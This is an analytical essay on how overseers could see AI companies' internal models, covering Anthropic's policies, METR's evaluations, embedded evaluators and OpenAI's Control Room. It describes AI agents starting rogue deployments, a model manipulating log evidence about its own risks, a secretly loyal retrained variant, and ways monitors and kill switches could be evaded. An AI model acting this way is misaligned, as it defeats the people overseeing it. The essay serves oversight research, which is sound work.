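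The plan may also be arriving later than Anthropic intended. In its roadmap, the company thought its models might be able to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research as soon as early 2027, and it expected to have achieved most of its goals, including this one, by then. It declared the automated research threshold met on 10 November, about seven weeks before the target date, and its October roadmap update had not reported the goal complete. The goal's wording also gives Anthropic some room, because the company could make substantial progress towards comprehensive records by January and still not have them. The policy is firmer, listing the goal among the things Anthropic "will" achieve at that threshold.

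AI would do much of the reading because no human team could get through records on this scale. But a model that reads the logs would be well placed to manipulate the evidence about its own risks. People could reduce this danger by checking random samples themselves.

The RSO has no written right to the records in either the policy or the public summary of the goal. The RSO oversees the policy's implementation and could presumably get access, but a written right would be more useful in a dispute. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can expect to see less. Both receive Anthropic's Risk Reports, where the company plans to include the project's status and any noteworthy findings. The directors and trustees would therefore learn what other people considered noteworthy, but they have no stated right to search the records themselves. They also receive the unredacted roadmap, so they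 may know more than the public about who will read the logs.

Some of the technical groundwork already exists. In October Anthropic reported that it had started digitally signing all of its internal "token traffic" (tokens are the small pieces of text that models process). The signatures let software check where data came from and whether anything has altered it. The signing grew out of a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic built the prototype because it feared that sophisticated attackers might modify its models after training. So far Anthropic has found one glitch through the signing, which was extremely rare and harmless.

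If each output carried a mark identifying the weights that produced it, software could compare those marks with the list of models and flag any unlisted copy for an overseer. Anthropic hasn't said that it makes this comparison. Its update also doesn't make clear whether the signatures on internal traffic identify the weights, as the prototype does, or only show that nobody has tampered with the text. Neither kind of signature would show what somebody was using a model for.

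### METR's pilot with four companies

The best-documented look at several companies' internal models came from an outside group, METR. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that ran from 16 February to 16 March. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

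Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time. The access included the models' raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes as it works on a problem. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, got the company's approval for any non-public details METR wanted to disclose, and then wrote the public report.

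METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. In a later summary of the pilot, METR added that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

These findings show that full visibility is harder to achieve than it might seem from a list of models. Staff compiling the list could record everything they know and still miss something an AI agent is doing by itself. An overseer who knew everything the company's employees know would miss it too.

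METR designed the exercise to assess whole companies periodically, independent of model releases, which suits internal models well. But by METR's account, the pilot was not meant to provide robust accountability. A company could withdraw silently at any point until it approved the use of its non-public information. If METR had found something embarrassing, the company could have left and the public might never have known it took part. The four named companies evidently stayed, but readers can't tell whether any others dropped out.

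Participating companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy.

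METR acknowledged an informal constraint. It depends on good working relationships with the companies, which influenced both the offer of a silent exit and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these compromises makes them more credible, but the report is not a sound basis for judging which of the four companies has the best view of its own models.

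METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but no report from a second round seems to have appeared by 5 December. On that date, METR's home page listed Amazon and the original four as partners in piloting frontier risk assessments, but gave no details of when or how Amazon had taken part.

### Why the most capable model isn't enough

Starting with the most capable models made sense for METR's purpose, because if the strongest agents couldn't keep a rogue deployment going, weaker ones probably couldn't either. But an overseer has other risks to consider, and a company's most capable model isn't always its most dangerous.

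The retrained copy, for example, may be no more capable than the original but much more willing to help with an attack. A specialised model might rank lower overall and still be better at finding security flaws. An older model may have wider access to a company's systems than a newer one. Anthropic at first restricted both Mythos Preview and Model 2 inside the company, so for a while their less capable predecessors may have had more opportunity to do damage.

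The company also chooses which model counts as the most capable, and an evaluator who has seen only that model can't check the choice. The most capable model can also change quickly. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview eight days after METR's pilot began.

Charnock and colleagues describe how deeply evaluators can examine a model. With black-box access, evaluators can only question the model and read its answers. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's internal activity and retrain it. The framework also considers how much information evaluators receive and how much time they have. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

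Their highest level combines white-box access with comprehensive information. An evaluator could have this for one model and not know that another existed. Full visibility requires coverage of every model as well as depth on each. Even shallow coverage can be valuable, because a bare list of a thousand models would at least help an overseer decide which ones to examine.

### External reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

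METR has reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessments since 2025. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It also drew on other internal materials, written answers and interviews. METR considered the review a big step towards rigorous outside scrutiny, but acknowledged that its methods wouldn't work against a developer trying to game the process.

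The current Responsible Scaling Policy sets demanding terms for a full external review. Anthropic can redact the reviewers' version only to comply with legal prohibitions or protect its legal rights, and at least one reviewer must see each section. Reviewers assess the reasoning, the information provided and the redactions in the public version. They can publish criticisms of Anthropic as long as they don't disclose confidential information. But the policy's list of topics for reviewers doesn't include whether Anthropic has left a model out, so even an excellent review could miss the retrained copy.

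Reviewers' access has varied in practice. In May 2026 METR judged that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, METR thought a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed it. The report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including this survey, internal test suites and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR had seen some of that evidence through other work with Anthropic, but didn't review whether the company was right to exclude it from the report.

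The review of the August report's misalignment section was lighter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions, but such a right could still make a reviewer more cautious. The policy's stricter terms probably didn't apply, because Anthropic hadn't yet concluded that any model had crossed the automated research threshold.

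### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR got a closer look between August and October 2026, when it investigated whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks there and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team also reviewed internal performance data for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power, staffing and employee surveys. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks.

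Lorica notes that even this team didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. It could study how fast the models were improving without a complete view of them, but it couldn't have ruled out the existence of an unlisted model.

The public saw much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers, which is a legitimate concern, especially for a company that worries about the speed of AI progress. METR could share its main conclusions freely. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers have a better idea of what is missing than they did after the pilot.

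One difference between the public and private evidence has become known. Anthropic said in its public August Risk Report that AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's public statement wasn't false, but it gave readers little idea of how close the estimate was to twofold.

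### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that each frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's, and said Anthropic would do so without waiting for the others. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that other frontier companies made similar commitments that month.

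On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving such access to a team from METR. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm, and had begun talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

According to InternetUA's Ukrainian article *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood"* (Sizov, 2026), the six researchers on the METR team have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR can tell the public whether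 it thinks a redaction is justified.

These terms are much stronger than the pilot's and improve on those of the 11-week inquiry, in which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. On paper, the embedded team comes closer than anyone else on the public record to being able to look at internal models without asking permission each time.

METR's researchers have the same tools as Anthropic's risk teams, but they may not see any projects the company keeps secret from those teams. Six people can also read only a tiny fraction of what AI agents do at a company this size. They would need a list of models, or software to search the logs, to have much chance of finding the copy made by three researchers.

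Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators who see only the final version of a model arrive too late. Tests at that stage couldn't have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face hack, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's models and also on its procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every deployment. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument is sound, particularly for models that never reach a final test because nobody intends to release them. In its principles, Apollo also warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

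Gyges (2026) is far more sceptical in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest. The Responsible Scaling Policy excludes people with family, romantic or household ties to Anthropic's staff from reviewing its Risk Reports, but it isn't clear whether the rule also covers embedded evaluators.

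A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic announced that it couldn't veto METR's publications, which answers part of the criticism. The point about authority still applies, because Anthropic invited the evaluators in and could presumably ask them to leave, although doing so quietly would be harder than it was for a company to withdraw quietly from the pilot. It is also unclear whether the team would have to tell the RSO or the board if it found a model missing from their reports.

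A law could make the access harder to withdraw. Anthropic has promised to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them, what access they need and how to protect their independence.

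## Whether one office should see everything

Full visibility would put a great deal of sensitive knowledge in one place, so it needs a strong justification. The main argument for it is about people as much as models:

1. A few insiders could do great harm with a powerful internal model.
2. Compartmentalisation could hide this from their colleagues.
3. Only someone who sees across the compartments could notice.
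4. Some office should therefore see across all of them.

A reader could accept the first three claims and still reject the conclusion, because an all-seeing office might cause more trouble than it prevented.

### What a few insiders could do

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest account of the danger. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in skills useful for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Even a dictator now depends on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders, but AI could do their work instead. The AI might be openly loyal to one leader, or have a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, or a few people might have exclusive access to it. Forethought, which published the report, considers leaders of frontier AI projects among the most likely people to attempt such a coup, along with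 heads of state and military officials.

Exclusive access is the most immediate of these worries, because a company that holds back its best models gives only insiders access to them, even if it has good reasons. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Apollo Research's 2025 report on internal deployment, makes the related argument that a company that automated its own research could gain a great deal of power while outsiders saw very little of it.

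Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends controls for everyone up to the chief executive. They are meant to support a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access couldn't use the models to greatly increase their chances of causing a catastrophe. The recommendation applies once models can automate research, so it has applied to Anthropic since November.

The case for oversight is stronger when it rests on abuses smaller than a coup. An insider could do serious damage by reading the directors' messages before a vote on the chief executive's future, or by breaking into a competitor's systems. Either would take far less than overthrowing a government. A sceptic could call a coup far-fetched, since controlling a model is not the same as commanding an army and the head of a famous company has a lot to lose. No public evidence shows anyone at the three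 companies attempting anything like a coup.

### Whether colleagues would find out

AI companies leak, and a plot involving several people might not stay secret for long. If ten people know about it and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

That figure depends heavily on who the people are and how many are needed. If the leader chose ten people for loyalty and each had a 2% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would fall to about 18%. If AI agents did most of the work and three ordinary employees were enough, it would be 27%. The worry about soldiers and civil servants applies within a company too, since fewer people would be in a position to object.

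Compartmentalisation also prevents misuse by limiting who can reach a model. Anthropic lists it among the likely defences against malicious insiders. It works well against most employees but less well against the leadership, who can usually choose the people in each compartment.

The third claim is too strong. An engineer who keeps the computing records might notice an odd job without knowing anything about the company's other projects, but probably couldn't check the explanation for it. If the job's owner called it a routine experiment, somebody would have to compare that description with the model and how people were using it. The argument therefore requires someone who can combine information from different compartments when something looks wrong, but not necessarily one person who reads everything.

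This also answers part of the objection that an overseer who sees everything would have too much detail to follow. Nobody could follow thousands of experiments, but an overseer could ask for a short list of copies of the strongest model that no longer refuse dangerous requests and that fewer than 20 people can use. Most entries would have innocent explanations, but the overseer would still need enough technical help to recognise one that didn't.

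### The dangers of an all-seeing overseer

An office that knew about every model would be an obvious target for spies. A foreign agency that recruited one person there might learn more than it could from a dozen engineers. The company could reduce the damage by keeping model weights and training methods out of the office's files, since an overseer can know that a model exists without having the means to copy it. But a thief could still use a list of the models to decide which ones to steal.

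The overseer might also side with the leadership, particularly if the chief executive controlled the appointment. Or the overseer could exploit the knowledge personally, by trading shares or helping a rival. Read-only access would help, because someone who can inspect a model's records but can't run the model has much less to seize. The company could also log the overseer's searches and have somebody else review them. This would reduce the problem but not eliminate it, because the reviewer would need some independence too.

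An overseer needs both information and, at a minimum, a protected way to reach people who can stop the work. OpenAI's old board had the power to dismiss the chief executive but often lacked information. An overseer with perfect information and no power would still have some influence, because people behave differently when they expect someone to notice. But if the overseer could report only to the chief executive, a chief executive who was involved in what the overseer found could ignore the report or remove the person who wrote it.

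### Eleven people and a private variant

Suppose a chief executive and ten trusted staff copy their company's best internal model. They retrain it on a few thousand examples so that it helps the chief executive with anything, including hacking, and hides this from everyone else. They record the project as an alignment experiment, which is plausible because researchers do build misbehaving models to study them. They then run the variant on a small share of the company's chips, with no plans to release it.

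At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) should have to approve the variant's use if it counts as a "relevant" deployment, but one of the eleven would first have to ask for approval. The next Risk Report might not help either, because whoever writes it would have to know about the variant, and the chief executive is one of the two people who approve the report. An RSO who also helped to run research might notice ten good people becoming hard to reach, but might also be someone the chief executive would want in the group.

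One of the ten could report the project anonymously, but the executive who can take complaints in place of the RSO may well answer to the chief executive. Anthropic guarantees that complaints about the RSO can go to someone on the board, but it doesn't guarantee this for complaints about the chief executive. The board should eventually learn of the complaint from its quarterly update, if whoever received the complaint recorded it honestly.

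OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt releases, but the variant would not be released. The leaders who brief the committee would be hiding the variant, probably from the company's directors too. The committee's best chance of finding it would be to demand a list of all weights in use, compiled by people outside the group. If it found the variant, it would be in a stronger position than the RSO, because OpenAI's nonprofit can replace the business's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive.

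An employee could also go to the committee, as Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three former members of OpenAI's safety staff, did after the company fired them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the SSC and two other bodies, they wrote that their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak, and that conduct the company had considered normal a month earlier now seemed to be grounds for sudden dismissal. They are defending their own conduct, and their complaint is mostly about open discussion and work with outside experts, not secret models. Still, anyone deciding whether to report the chief executive would probably think about what had happened to them.

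Google DeepMind's leader would have to hide the variant from a much larger parent company. This would be harder because people elsewhere in Google probably keep many of the relevant computing records. But the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) isn't known to see those records, and no public rule would require the team to show the council an experimental variant. Google's security staff or internal auditors seem more likely than the council to find the variant.

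In all three companies, then, discovery would depend mainly on a member of the group losing their nerve or on a record-keeper outside it. An overseer with direct access to the records could considerably improve the chance of discovery through the records.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Companies can also have good reasons for keeping knowledge to a few people. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, and the companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public. But VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power.

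Anyone who learned the methods could try to do the same, so the companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld even the exact dates of the discoveries. According to VandeHei, the companies and the Trump administration had begun talking privately in the summer, and the discoveries stayed secret for months.

So AI companies can keep an important secret when they try. That supports the claim that compartmentalisation can hide things, though it doesn't prove that a plot would stay hidden as long. The people who kept quiet about the weaknesses had a good reason, and the companies had told the government, neither of which would be true of a plot.

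The public record is much clearer about which governments knew than about which overseers did. VandeHei names the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA in turn briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The joint statement doesn't mention the RSO, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the SSC or either company's board. No public confirmation has turned up that any of them was informed.

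This omission is weak evidence, because there was little reason for a short statement about cryptography to list internal committees, and some of these people very probably knew. But the written rules didn't clearly guarantee that they would be told. Anthropic's policy no longer covers cyber operations, and skill at breaking codes isn't enough by itself to bring an internal model into a Risk Report. The SSC had a stronger claim to be told, since it oversees security as well as safety. One of its members, Paul Christiano, also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but because of his recusal there, he would have had to hear about the discovery from OpenAI.

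The NSA may already see more than some of the companies' own overseers. VandeHei reports that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". His article doesn't name the models or say how the agency learns about them, so it isn't evidence that the NSA sees everything.

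According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. If the sources are right, an outside overseer stopped a line of internal research unrelated to a product launch, which none of the three offices is publicly known to have done.

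But the NSA also has a strong interest in what it would oversee. It is considering a requirement that it be the first to see any significant AI-assisted code-breaking result. The agency could use such a result to protect the country's systems, to spy on other people's, or both, and the public would have little chance of finding out which. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government is right to decide "who sees what when" in this field. He may be correct about cryptography, but the arrangement shows how an overseer can gain an advantage from what it sees.

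The NSA is also considering requiring people in the industry to hold US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. Geo News reports that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own research. Directors and outside evaluators without clearances might also lose access. At OpenAI, much of the oversight of this work might then fall to Paul Nakasone, the SSC member who ran the NSA until 2024. He would understand the subject but would be overseeing research that his former agency wanted to control.

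An overseer could have done a useful job here knowing only that an unreleased model had found a serious weakness, how many people could use that model, and when the company had told the government. That would have been enough to ask whether the model needed tighter controls, without learning the mathematics or how to break anything.

### Other ways to divide the view

Several overseers could share the knowledge instead. Similarly, Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers give several parties access to frontier models, so that no small group has them alone. They also want companies to enforce rules against misuse and audit models for secret loyalties.

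Several overseers are harder to corrupt than one, but more likely to leak. Suppose each of three overseers has a 5% chance of siding with a dishonest leadership and a 5% chance of leaking. If these chances are independent, all three will side with the leadership in about one case in 8,000, and at least one will leak in about 14% of cases. The risk that all three side with the leadership is higher if the chief executive picks them all. The added risk of a leak is probably worth accepting when the secret is that a model exists, but much less so when it is something like a method of breaking encryption.

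In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, will assess the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Dividing the work among four groups could also recreate the original problem, because each might do its own part well while nobody looked for a model that fell outside all four assignments.

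A complete list with restricted detail would deal with that more directly. Every set of weights would have an entry recording its parent model, its approximate abilities, the number of people with access and a one-line purpose. Several overseers could see all the entries. Opening the files behind an entry might require two overseers to agree, and the chief executive would have no vote. In the cryptography case, the overseers could have learned that the model existed without seeing its results. The one-line purpose is the weak point, because the private variant would be listed as an "alignment experiment". Random inspections would be needed to make false labels risky.

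In the third design, software monitors the work and reports to the board. OpenAI has already built some of the software this would require. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and can stop their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

*OpenAI Deploys "Control Room" Control System* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, explains how the system stops a job. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of a model in training and can raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job sends a request to run the model, the software checks the job's permission and blocks the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because stored permissions take time to expire. If Control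 Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software blocks all such requests until the service returns. By November the system covered all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company was extending it to other research.

This would make the private variant harder to hide. Control Room might miss the retraining, since retraining a model on fixed examples doesn't necessarily require running it to produce text. But it should register the variant once the group started using it for research. Whether anyone became suspicious would depend on what the monitors looked for. OpenAI built the system to catch misbehaving models, and a variant that faithfully helped the company's chief executive might not appear to be misbehaving.

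The monitors are also models, so a group that could give one model a secret loyalty might do the same to the model watching it. A chief executive could also order staff to exempt a project from monitoring. To guard against this, the system would have to send every exemption and every change to its rules straight to directors who don't work for the company, with a copy that management couldn't edit. Reporting to the whole board wouldn't be enough at OpenAI, because Sam Altman, the chief executive, sits on it.

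The SSC could also use the same connection to send instructions back. If it had the right to order a stop through Control Room, it could shut down an internal model in less than a minute. Its agreements with California and Delaware don't clearly give it that right.
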